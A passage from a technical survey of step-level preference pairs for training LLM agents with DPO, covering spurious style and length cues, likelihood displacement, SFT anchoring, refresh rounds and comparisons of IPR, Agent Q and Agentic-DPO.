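| The student's sample beside an expert's path | the expert | style, length, reasoning written after the fact, good alternatives marked as wrong |
| A weaker model | a stronger model | style, length, format errors |
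| An error inserted on purpose | the original step | errors that are too easy, traces of the rule that made them |
| A sibling in a search tree | the student | equally good steps marked as wrong, the critic's taste |
| A mistake that someone corrected | a person or stronger model | style, reasoning written after the fact |

The style and length of answers depend heavily on which models write them. Curci and colleagues studied pairs in which a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller one writes every rejected answer. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, and Gemma2-27B did so in 87% of its pairs with Gemma2-9B. In pairs from the OLMo2 family, length barely helped to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

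Formatting could still reveal which model wrote an answer. On school mathematics, a simple classifier using only features such as bold text and hash signs reached an AUROC of 0.83 on one OLMo2 pairing. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly selected chosen answer above a randomly selected rejected one. On another pairing of models, it reached 1.00. The OLMo2 data also gave poor results in DPO even though the loss corrected for length, so length was not the only problem.

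Chosen and rejected attempts can also differ in how often they contain format errors. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs attempts by two weak search agents, with the larger model's attempt as chosen. It removes badly formatted attempts from the chosen side but keeps them on the rejected side to preserve the negative signal. If 30% of rejected attempts contain a format error and no chosen attempt does, a classifier that uses only format, and guesses at random when neither attempt has an error, will identify the chosen attempt 65% of the time.

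Such pairs may not even teach the format. In preliminary experiments by Sun and colleagues, DPO lowered the student's share of correctly formatted output from 97% to 83%. The share returned to 97% after they switched to ORPO, a preference loss with a supervised term. This is a good reason to teach format with SFT and keep malformed steps out of the pairs, as Agentic-DPO does.

Some rejected actions contain errors so obvious that a scorer learns little about the task from them. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, examined step pairs for training a scorer of web actions, in which several models had supplied the rejected actions. Only 24% of the pairs had two actions of the same type that each referred to an element on the page. In the rest, a scorer could often identify the rejected action by spotting a nonexistent element or a mismatch such as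 typing instead of clicking.

Peng and colleagues instead construct the wrong action from a map of each website's elements. They use six rules to generate plausible mistakes, such as opening the 1984 film *Dune* instead of the 2021 one, or pressing "search" before typing anything. This raised the share of closely matched pairs from 24% to 75%. The old and new pairs came from the same demonstrations, and scorers trained on the new pairs did better on average across six base models. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of wrong actions matters, although the experiment trained scorers, not agents.

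Rules can also create unintended differences, though. These six never produce scrolling, going back or answering the user as the wrong action, but the successful demonstrations contain such steps. Every scroll in the data is therefore a chosen action, and a scorer could learn that scrolling is always right. Random sampling may also create differences. In Step-Controlled DPO, Lu and colleagues sample more randomly until the model makes an error, so a scorer could learn to identify rejected steps by their odd wording.

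### Good steps on the rejected side

If a rejected step is actually good, a model can learn to tell chosen from rejected steps by the expert's habits instead of by quality. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) samples five candidate web actions from various models, keeps those that differ from the expert's action as rejected, and uses rules to filter out valid alternatives.

*ReachAgent* (2025), which trains phone agents, gives an action the highest grade if it lies on any path that completes the task in as few steps as the reference path. In the shopping task, a differently worded search that finds the right sneakers would get this grade. A careful agent's choice to read the description first would not, because it makes the path longer.

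Peng and colleagues ask a strong model to compare each pair five times and discard the pair only if the model prefers the supposedly wrong action every time. This removed 179 of 10,000 pairs, but more than 1.8% of the rejected actions may have been acceptable. If two actions are equally good and the model picks between them at random, it prefers the rejected one all five times in only 3% of cases, so the filter keeps 97% of such pairs. Dropping pairs with divided votes would remove far more of them, along with some hard but correct comparisons.

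### Reasoning written after the fact

The reasoning in a chosen step may come from an author who already knew the right action, as in IPR's ALFWorld demonstrations and probably in the *UI-TARS* corrections. Such reasoning is likely to argue for a single action, whereas a student still deciding may consider several, so DPO can reward sounding certain.

Using the same model to write both the chosen and rejected steps does not fully prevent unintended differences. In *G-Zero* (2026), one model writes both answers to open-ended writing tasks, but it sees a hint only when writing the chosen one. Some hinted answers are very different from anything the model would write without the hint, and *G-Zero* detects these by a very large shift in log-probability. An agent's hinted step can also refer to facts from the hint that are missing from the prefix during training.

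Pairs from the agent's own history avoid most of this. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026) pairs an action that failed in a state with the action that later succeeded there. Both actions come from real attempts, so nobody has to invent a correction. The later attempt may still have used information that the first one lacked.

Siblings in a search tree also come from the same model, but selecting pairs with a critic can reintroduce an unintended difference between chosen and rejected steps. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and pair the four correct solutions that a learned scorer rates highest with the four incorrect ones it rates lowest. If the scorer gives higher ratings to a certain phrasing, this selection makes that phrasing more common among the chosen solutions.

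### Separating the decision from its surface form

Chen and Yuille treat an agent's output as a decision written in some format $\phi$. A decision might be to look up a customer by name and postcode, and the format determines the name of the tool and the punctuation around it. In Agentic-DPO, they approximate the log-probability of action $u$ in state $s$ as $G(u \mid s) + H(\phi \mid s, u)$, where $G$ scores the decision and $H$ scores its surface form. For the expert's action $u^+$ and the student's action $u^-$, the difference is

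$$\underbrace{G(u^+ \mid s) - G(u^- \mid s)}_{\text{decision}} \;+\; \underbrace{H(\phi \mid s,u^+) - H(\phi \mid s,u^-)}_{\text{surface form}}.$$

The DPO loss depends on the log-probabilities of a step's tokens only through their sum. If all the pairs use a single format, the model can increase this sum by learning that one tool's name is a likely string, without learning when to use the tool.

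Chen and Yuille's remedy is to write each pair in four formats: the original, a different layout for tool calls, the original layout with renamed tools, and the new layout with renamed tools. In one τ-bench example, "find_user_id_by_name_zip" becomes "lookup_customer_by_name_zip". Each time a pair comes up, the program picks a format at random and applies it to the prompt and both actions. If the surface part favours the expert's action in some formats and the student's in others, its gradient averages out, while the decision part stays the same. Four formats do not guarantee this balance, so they present it as a condition rather than a result.

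They tested the remedy on StableToolBench and on a perturbed copy of it. The perturbations rename tools, shuffle arguments, add irrelevant tools or change the prompt in other ways that leave the right decision unchanged. The full method also inserts harmless mistakes into the history, and Chen and Yuille count both techniques as one kind of augmentation. Each cell gives accuracy on the ordinary test, accuracy on the perturbed test and the gap between them:

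| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 / 85.5 / 5.4 | 76.5 / 72.8 / 3.7 |
| Without the extra formats | 88.5 / 75.3 / 13.2 | 75.8 / 61.2 / 14.6 |
| Without the inserted mistakes | 89.2 / 78.5 / 10.7 | 76.1 / 65.3 / 10.8 |
| Without either | 88.0 / 76.6 / 11.4 | 74.4 / 64.0 / 10.4 |
| Plain SFT | 57.1 / 52.3 / 4.8 | 65.4 / 50.1 / 15.3 |

Without the augmentation, the gap grew from about 5 to 11 points on Qwen3.5-2B and from about 4 to 10 on Gemma3-4B. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell by only two or three points, so a developer who tested the agent in its training format would barely notice. Removing the formats alone widened the gap more than removing both techniques, which is unlikely to be a real effect. Scores on the perturbed test varied by two to four points between training runs, so the order of the three reduced versions is not reliable.

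The results support the remedy more strongly than the explanation that DPO rewarded surface form. On Qwen3.5-2B, the gap was 4.8 points with plain SFT and 11.4 points with preference training without augmentation, which fits that explanation. On Gemma3-4B, however, the gap was already 15.3 points with plain SFT, so sensitivity to format can arise without preference pairs.

The benefit extends beyond the formats used in training. Qwen3.5-2B scored 89.6% on the two perturbations that resemble those formats and 86.9% on the seven that do not. It is less clear how much of this robustness comes from the pairs, because Chen and Yuille report two different scores for SFT with the same augmentation, 81.1% on the perturbed test in their main results and about 61% in the breakdown by perturbation.

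Reformatting a message also doesn't change its content. If the expert always thanks the customer and the student never does, that difference remains in all four formats. Agentic-DPO leaves reasoning out of its loss, so it avoids style cues in the reasoning, but a developer who trains on full steps would need to deal with those cues separately.

### Who should write the chosen step?

If the student writes both steps, they don't differ in authorship. *Step-DPO* states that self-generated data works better than data written by people or by GPT-4, but its experiment compares self-generated data only with GPT-4's. In one version, GPT-4 corrected the first wrong step of a mathematical solution. In the other, the student sampled new solutions from the prefix before that step, and the chosen step was the first new step of a solution that reached the right answer.

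| Training of Qwen2-7B | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.8% |
| Step-DPO with GPT-4's corrections | 55.1% |
| Step-DPO with the student's own steps | 55.8% |

The model trained on self-generated chosen steps solved 35 more problems out of 5,000 than the one trained on GPT-4's corrections, but the comparison uses one base model and apparently one training run of each kind. The gap may also reflect better checking, because every self-generated step had led to a correct answer, and Lai and colleagues describe no such test for GPT-4's corrections. They attribute the gap to the low probability the student gives GPT-4's wording, which DPO struggles to raise. The experiment cannot separate that explanation from a style cue.

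In a later study, *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models on pairs of complete answers. The loss fell almost to zero within a few training steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer and the student wrote the rejected one, but it fell slowly when a reward model ranked the student's own answers. The models trained only on their own answers were much safer when tested with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. On general benchmarks, the two kinds of data gave almost the same results. For Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen-2.5-7B, the average scores were the same to two decimals.

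Using a stronger model to write the chosen responses can also help. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a small model to write the rejected solutions and increasingly capable models to write the chosen ones. Although all the training problems were mathematical, results in mathematics hardly changed, while those in science and programming improved steadily. The quality gap between chosen and rejected solutions also widened, so better content seems to have outweighed any extra difference in style. Pan and colleagues likewise found that better chosen responses consistently improved DPO, whereas changing the quality of the rejected ones had little effect.

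Sun and colleagues found similar results for agents. They trained Qwen3-8B on preference pairs built from two weaker agents' attempts, using model size to decide which attempt was preferred. With the best pair of agents, this raised its average on search questions by about three points. A model can therefore still learn something useful when one agent always produces the chosen attempt and the other always produces the rejected one.

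None of these experiments changed only who wrote individual steps in an agent's task. If the student sometimes takes a good step, using that step as the chosen one seems safer, since it takes little extra work and removes a known cue. If the student never does, the expert's better decision is probably worth the difference in style, provided the developer then tries to reduce that difference.

### Predicting the label without the prefix

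A small classifier can show whether the pairs contain a cue that gives away the chosen step. The developer trains it to pick the chosen step without seeing the prefix, then tests it on other tasks. Curci and colleagues trained such a classifier on formatting features, and put all answers to a given prompt in either the training set or the test set. Wang and colleagues used a linear classifier and found that data was associated with less safe models when its chosen and rejected answers were easier to tell apart. Both studies used complete answers, and neither tested agent steps, though applying the check to them is a reasonable extension.

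A high score can also reflect real mistakes by the student. If the student often buys too early, "Buy" will be common among the rejected steps, and the classifier will detect this. It helps to run the check twice, once on the actions and once on the reasoning with the names of products, tools and buttons removed. If the second classifier does well, style is the likely cause. With 400 held-out pairs, guessing gives an accuracy between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so 60% is worth investigating.

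For clicks, the equivalent is a rule that ignores the task and uses only an element's position or size. *Bel* (2026), on choosing actions from screenshots, compares its scorer with the best such rule. If the right element is usually the largest on the screen, such a rule will do well, so a scorer's accuracy means little unless the scorer beats it.

Comparing chosen and rejected steps by length and author is even simpler, and Curci and colleagues' figures show that it can reveal a strong cue. The developer should make these comparisons separately for each kind of page or action. Suppose the expert writes more than the student on 90% of product pages and less on 90% of results pages. If both kinds of page are equally common, length doesn't predict the label overall, but it does so 90% of the time on each kind of page. The model's input includes the page, so the model can use this cue.

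### Executing a sample of rejected steps

To find out how many rejected steps were acceptable, a developer can execute a random sample and look at what happens. This is a proposal, but Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, measured how well automatic judges would do the looking. The judges saw screenshots from before and after 1,082 phone actions and decided whether each action was a valid step towards the goal. The last column shows what each judge would report if 20% of a developer's rejected steps were in fact valid:

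| Judge | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps rejected | Reported share of valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 95% | 14% |
| Q-Reflector | 87% | 76% | 36% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 92% | 58% | 52% |

The same data could therefore look fairly clean or mostly wrong, depending on the judge. Newer models may do better, but it is still worth checking a judge against human labels from the same environment and correcting for its error rates. A valid step can also be worse than the chosen one, and only rollouts from both steps would show this.

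### Breaking the link between style and label

If a cue remains, the developer can add pairs in which the rejected step has the feature that usually marks the chosen one. In the shopping task, the developer could change the request to plain black sneakers and ask the expert for the next step. The expert would write "Reviewing the page." and click "black". Once the original request is restored, this step is wrong but still in the expert's style, so it can serve as the rejected step. The chosen step can be one of the student's own, such as "Okay, next." followed by a click on "black and blue". The expert's reasoning must not mention the altered request, or it will introduce a new cue.

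A few reversed pairs are not enough to remove the link between the opening and the label. In the earlier example, the opening predicted the label 90% of the time. If 10% of all pairs are reversed, this falls to 82%, and if 25% are, it falls to 70%. It reaches 50% only when half of the pairs are reversed.

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) identifies the frequency of such counterexamples as an important factor in whether a model learns a shortcut. This supports the idea of using reversed pairs for agent steps, but they remain a proposal.

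A related approach is to use more than two models as authors, which Curci and colleagues tested on complete answers. They divided nine models into three tiers and always preferred the answer from the higher tier, so the middle models wrote both chosen and rejected answers. Compared with the average for a single pair of authors, this improved the results of three of the four student models. For Gemma2-2B, for example, the gain from DPO rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points but stayed well below the gain from judge-ranked data. Sun and colleagues found that training on a mixture of pairs from several model families did worse than training on the best single pair. Mixing authors therefore seems useful mainly when the developer does not know which pair is best.

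A final check, also a proposal, is to train a second copy of the student on the same pairs with the labels shuffled, because an agent may improve after DPO without learning the distinction the labels were meant to teach. Lee and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical solutions written by a single smaller model. Its average score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when they trained it to prefer correct solutions, and it also improved when they trained it to prefer incorrect ones.

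## How the pairs behave in DPO training

DPO widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected step, but it can do so while making the chosen step less likely. Take the product page in the shopping task, with "Back to search" as a third action that appears in no preference pair. Training on the two colour clicks could end in either of these ways:

| Action | Reference policy | Intended result | Displaced result |
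|---|---|---|---|
| "black and blue" (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| "black" (rejected) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| "Back to search" (in no pair) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The chosen click is 1.5 times as likely as the rejected one in both results, so both have a loss of 0.648 with $\beta = 0.1$. But in the displaced result, the agent usually leaves the page of the right sneakers.

The result depends on how the model's parameters connect the three actions. The chosen click would always gain probability if each action had its own parameter, but in a language model the actions share parameters. The model scores each action by taking the dot product of its internal state, a vector $h$, and a vector for that action, and a higher score gives a higher probability. Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "black and blue", (2, 0) for "black" and (0, 3) for "Back to search", and training changes only $h$.

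DPO then moves $h$ in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one, (0, 1). The first component, which might stand for "select a colour now", cancels because both clicks share it. Each unit of movement raises the scores by 1, 0 and 3, so "Back to search" gains the most. The probability of the chosen click stays near 0.30 at first and then drops to 0.17, as in the table. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a real model with half a billion parameters, where the probability of the chosen responses rose slightly before falling and that of the rejected ones fell throughout.

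### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of chosen responses *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good responses and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the main gains were in variants such as "yes". These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.

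Their theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the two responses similarly. To measure this, they add up the model's internal states just before each token of the chosen response, giving $H^+$, and do the same for the rejected response, giving $H^-$. The similarity score, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

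They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a dataset of chat answers, each group with a different score. Chosen answers always lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this loss.

Displacement reduced refusals when two chat models were trained to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and for over 70% of requests both were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Filtering stopped working when more than about 15% of the pairs were kept.

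Branched pairs share some of these features. Two good searches in different words resemble two refusals, so a mislabelled pair of good siblings can do more harm than teaching an arbitrary preference. Two clicks that differ only in their last token have identical internal states before every token, so $H^+ = H^-$ and the score is zero, the highest possible when the two sums have the same magnitude. A strict filter would therefore tend to remove pairs whose outcome depends on one word, such as the colour clicks. It seems better to use the score as a warning and check whether the chosen steps are losing probability.

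None of these experiments involved agents. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, later found displacement in agents that answer questions by searching, but these agents were trained with GRPO instead of DPO. Between about steps 60 and 120 of training, the reward rose while the probability the model assigned to correct attempts fell. That probability then dropped sharply and training collapsed.

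One cause of the collapse was that training penalised good searches in failed attempts. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt. Penalising updates that lowered the probability of actions in successful attempts prevented the collapse in all four models. For the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, average accuracy rose from 33.6%, its best before the collapse, to 44.1%.

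Pairs that branch after the good search avoid this cause because the search is part of the shared prefix. They don't reduce the similarity of internal representations, which is another cause in the paper's theory, and may increase it.

### Which side of the pair matters more

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether the chosen or the rejected responses matter more in DPO training. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses largely determine how good the trained model is. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues conclude that the rejected responses dominate the loss.

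Pan and colleagues sorted chat answers into five quality levels and varied one side of the pairs at a time. The table gives the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation:

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| lowest level but one | worst | 25.8% |
| best | worst | 36.5% |
| best | second best | 33.6% |

Better chosen answers added 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected answers with much better ones cost only 2.9.

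They also prove that DPO is close to SFT when the chosen responses stay fixed, the current model keeps supplying fresh rejected ones, and $\beta$ is small. The reason is that the push against the rejected responses averages out. For samples from the model itself,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. Only the push towards the chosen responses remains, along with a weak pull towards the reference policy. In their experiment, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, and further SFT on the same chosen answers reached 35.8%. On the other four benchmarks, the two differed by less than one point.

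Cho and colleagues instead examine a fixed pair and point out that the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. They add that the derivative with respect to the rejected probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The derivative argument overstates the imbalance, since DPO gives the two log-probabilities coefficients of equal size. The point about the minimum is correct, however, and it describes the displaced result in the shopping example.

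The two conclusions are mostly compatible, because one concerns data quality and the other concerns what happens to a given pair during long training. They conflict on responses that appear in no pair. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that a gradient step leaves the probability of such responses unchanged. This can't hold in general, because if the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. Cho and colleagues observed such gains in a small artificial task with four responses per prompt, as did Razin and colleagues in language models.

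For step-level data, it makes sense to put most of the effort into the chosen steps. The finding that the quality of rejected answers matters little comes from long chat answers and transfers less well to step-level data. Experiments with web-action scorers showed that a rejected action that refers to a nonexistent button contains no information about the task.

### The added SFT term

The usual protection against displacement is to add an SFT loss on the chosen side:

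$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

In the shopping example, SFT moves the internal state towards the chosen vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all three vectors. At the start, this direction is (2, 1) − (1.6, 0.9) = (0.4, 0.1). It mostly strengthens the first component, which DPO cancelled, so both colour clicks become more likely and "Back to search" becomes less likely. DPO then only has to separate the two colours.

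Xiong and colleagues added the term to IPR because agents usually have far fewer correct actions than incorrect ones. Lowering one wrong action therefore gives no assurance that a correct one will replace it. Their ablation supports this (average rewards, multiplied by 100):

| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| IPR without the SFT term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |
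| Full IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |

Without the term, the InterCodeSQL agent performed much worse after preference training than before it. Displacement is a plausible explanation, because the agent can write any database query on this benchmark and many wrong queries could gain the probability that the chosen steps lose. However, the ablation results include only rewards, which don't show whether the chosen steps became less likely.

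Agentic-DPO uses SFT before preference training, as the warm-up without which its accuracy falls to 0%, and during it, as what Chen and Yuille call an anchor. These are the accuracies on the ordinary StableToolBench test:

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with the extra formats, no preference pairs | 83.4% | 72.4% |
| Agentic-DPO without the anchor | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 76.5% |

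Without the anchor, scores are about ten points below those of SFT with the same format augmentation. As in InterCodeSQL, preference training by itself seems to have damaged an agent that was already fairly good.

The SFT term also has drawbacks. When Cho and colleagues trained a small model for 100 passes over a small dataset, DPO with an SFT term pushed the chosen answers towards a probability of 100% and moved the model far from the reference policy. Its weight is also hard to set. In their analysis of a single pair, a weight of 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, 1 worked well, and 10 distorted the loss. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), which trains a planner for agents, caps the weight at 1 for a similar reason.

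Cho and colleagues instead change the rejected side of the loss. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its probabilities under the current model and the reference policy. If the two are weighted equally, lowering the response's probability to zero can at most halve the mixture, so the loss can fall further only if the chosen response becomes more likely. Cho and colleagues prove for a single pair that the chosen response's probability never drops below half its starting value if the loss falls at every step. On an instruction-following test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO, 73.5 with DPO plus SFT and 72.7 with DPO. Each result comes from one training run, and none involves an agent.

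### How much of the update comes from the preferences

Adding SFT makes it harder to tell which part of the training improved the agent. The combined loss pushes up the log-probability of the chosen step with a coefficient of

$$\lambda + \beta\,\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin. At the start $m = 0$, so DPO contributes $\beta/2$. Agentic-DPO uses $\beta = 0.008$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives 0.004 from DPO and 0.5 from SFT, a ratio of 1 to 125. Its length scaling widens the ratio further:

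| Method | $\beta$ | SFT weight | SFT push divided by DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR, each of its two DPO losses | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 | 20 to 4 |
| Agentic-DPO before length scaling | 0.008 | 0.5 | 125 |
| Agentic-DPO, 25-token action | 0.0016 | 0.5 | 625 |
| Agentic-DPO, 100-token action | 0.0008 | 0.5 | 1,250 |

As training proceeds and the margin grows, $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks and the DPO share becomes smaller still.

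Chen and Yuille describe the preference update as only an order of magnitude weaker than the SFT update. Both descriptions can be right, because the SFT gradient fades once the model has nearly learned the expert's step. If there are two possible actions and the expert's has probability $p$, the ratio between the full gradients is $125(1-p)$ before length scaling. This ratio is 12.5 at $p = 0.9$ and 1.25 at $p = 0.99$. But at $p = 0.99$, four samples include a wrong step in only 4% of states, so few states yield a pair. The ratio would also be smaller if the training code averages the SFT loss over tokens, as much software does, instead of summing it as in the published formula. For a 25-token action, it would then be 25 instead of 625.

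The published formulas imply that most of the early update in Agentic-DPO is SFT. Even the DPO part works partly like SFT, for the reason Pan and colleagues give. Removing the expert's step from the student's samples does not change this much, because lowering all the wrong steps in proportion to their probability is the same as raising the right one. Agentic-DPO differs from SFT in choosing the most probable wrong sample, which concentrates the decrease in probability on the student's main mistake.

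The full method still beat SFT with the same augmentation by 7.5 points on Qwen3.5-2B and 4.1 on Gemma3-4B. These gains may come from the preference loss or from how the method selects its data. It skips states where all of the student's valid samples match the expert, so the SFT term also trains on the states where the student still makes mistakes. Setting $\beta$ to zero while keeping the same states, rounds and number of updates would separate the two explanations, but Chen and Yuille's ablations do not include this test.

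Removing the SFT anchor does not answer the question either. Most language-model training uses a version of the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. If Agentic-DPO does too, the small DPO gradient produces updates of normal size once the SFT term is removed. The poor results without the anchor then show what DPO does alone, but are little evidence of its effect when it is a small part of the total.

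### When rejected steps go out of date

Preference pairs become less useful as the student improves. Suppose training has reduced the probability of "black" from 0.50 to 0.01 without changing that of the chosen click. The student now makes this mistake once in a hundred visits, so more training on the pair can prevent few mistakes. Yet with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on the pair's gradient has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.40. Reducing the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 would increase the margin as much as reducing it from 0.50 to 0.05, but would prevent far fewer mistakes.

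Sampling again from the current student replaces outdated mistakes and can also correct displacement. After displacement, "Back to search" would probably become the new rejected step.

Chen and Yuille tested up to five refresh rounds on StableToolBench. The 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds and then began to overfit. The 4-billion model improved more slowly without clear overfitting, and the 9-billion model peaked after one round. Chen and Yuille suggest that a larger model's first mistakes are already close to the boundary between right and wrong actions. A simpler explanation is that the largest model had little room to improve, since it scored 92.2% before preference training and 94.1% with the full method.

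IPR also refreshes the student's steps, and Xiong and colleagues measured its results after each round:

| Round | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 59.2 | 74.7 |
| 4 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 71.4 |

Scores peaked in the fourth round on WebShop and InterCodeSQL and in the third on ALFWorld. Each drop in the fifth round is small for test sets of 134 to 200 tasks, but all three scores fell. Xiong and colleagues suspect overfitting from exploring the same training tasks too much. New samples do not prevent overfitting, because the tasks, expert prefixes and chosen steps stay the same. SelSkill's success rate also fell in its fourth round, when few usable forks remained.

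The reference policy also matters in repeated training. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows, in a simplified model of repeated DPO, that the policy can collapse onto a single response if each round uses the latest model as its reference. Agentic-DPO avoids this risk by using the model from the end of the warm-up as its reference in every round.

A developer can detect displacement and overfitting by tracking the log-probability of chosen steps and the agent's success on held-out tasks. The margin alone is not enough, because it keeps growing when displacement occurs. The held-out tasks should be separate from the final test set. For each benchmark, Xiong and colleagues report the round that scored best on the test tasks, which probably makes IPR's peak scores slightly too high.

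## Whether step-level pairs train better agents

More training on good data can improve an agent whatever its form, so the useful comparison is with the same model trained on pairs of whole trajectories. Researchers have made this comparison for three step-level methods, and for IPR two groups have made it:

| Step-level method | Model | Benchmark | Score with trajectory pairs | Score with the step-level method |
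|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPR, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | average of four scores | 66.4 | 69.4 |
| IPR, 2025 re-run | Qwen2.5-7B | average of six scores | 63.47 ± 0.47 | 63.82 ± 0.69 |
| IPR, 2025 re-run | Qwen2.5-1.5B | average of six scores | 55.43 ± 0.86 | 55.49 ± 0.78 |
| Agent Q | xLAM-v0.1-r | WebShop | 37.5 or 40.6 | 0.9 higher |
| Agent Q without its critic | Llama-3-70B | OpenTable | 71.8 | 75.2 |
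| Agent Q | Llama-3-70B | OpenTable | 71.8 | 81.7 |
| Agentic-DPO | Qwen3.5-2B | τ-bench, shop tasks | 28.5 ± 2.2 | 35.2 ± 1.6 |
| Agentic-DPO | Qwen3.5-4B | τ-bench, shop tasks | 32.6 ± 1.9 | 38.5 ± 1.4 |
| Agentic-DPO | Qwen3.5-9B | τ-bench, shop tasks | 20.9 ± 11.8 | 41.4 ± 3.5 |

The step-level method scores higher in every row, but its lead ranges from 0.06 to 20.5 points. IPR adds step-level pairs to trajectory pairs, while Agent Q and Agentic-DPO replace trajectory pairs with step-level ones. The ± values are the spread between three training runs, which the 2024 results for IPR and Agent Q don't include.

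### IPR's lead over ETO in 2024

Xiong and colleagues report that IPR beat ETO by 5.8% on WebShop and 7.2% on InterCodeSQL in relative terms, or by 3.9 and 4.1 points. On ALFWorld, it led by 1.7 points in familiar rooms and 2.3 in unseen ones, a difference of two or three games in each case. However, IPR also beat ETO on WebShop and InterCodeSQL with three other models, by 2.3 to 5.8 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to favour the same method every time.

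Their ablation allows a more direct comparison, because it removes each kind of pair in turn and keeps the SFT term:

| Preference pairs in the loss | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories only | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Step-level only | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Both (full IPR) | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |

Removing the step-level pairs lowered performance by 3.3 to 4.9 points, while removing the trajectory pairs lowered it by 1.1 to 2.3, so the step-level pairs seem to contribute more. But they also give the model more data. A task with a ten-step expert trajectory can yield ten step-level pairs, while a single student attempt yields only one trajectory pair. Separating the effect of branching from that of data quantity would require sampling several student attempts per task and training on an equal number of trajectory pairs.

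### The 2025 re-run

Gao and colleagues reran ETO and IPR as baselines for HPL, their method that adds groups of steps, and found almost no difference between the two. IPR led by 0.35 points with the 7B model and 0.06 with the 1.5B model. The standard errors of these differences are about 0.5 and 0.7, so a lead of three points would have been easy to see.

How they average the scores does not explain the change. They count both the average reward and the rate of full success on WebShop and InterCodeSQL, which gives six scores instead of four. With only the four scores that Xiong and colleagues used, IPR leads by 0.36 and 0.25.

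The number of rounds is a better explanation. Gao and colleagues collected data once, with a frozen model, before training. Xiong and colleagues collected new pairs in every round, and IPR did not beat ETO's best scores on all three benchmarks until the third round. After one round, it was below them on all three. Comparing IPR's first round with ETO's best scores favors ETO, but it shows that IPR's 2024 lead depended on repeated rounds.

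Training settings may matter too. Xiong and colleagues searched learning rates from 1e-5 to 5e-5. Gao and colleagues list 1e-6 to 3e-6 for HPL's preference stage, and if they used the same values for IPR, its updates were much smaller than in the original. Differences in the starting model are a weaker explanation. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B had a higher four-score average than Llama-2-7B (67.1 against 60.6) and Qwen2.5-1.5B had a lower one (57.9), yet IPR had no lead with either Qwen model.

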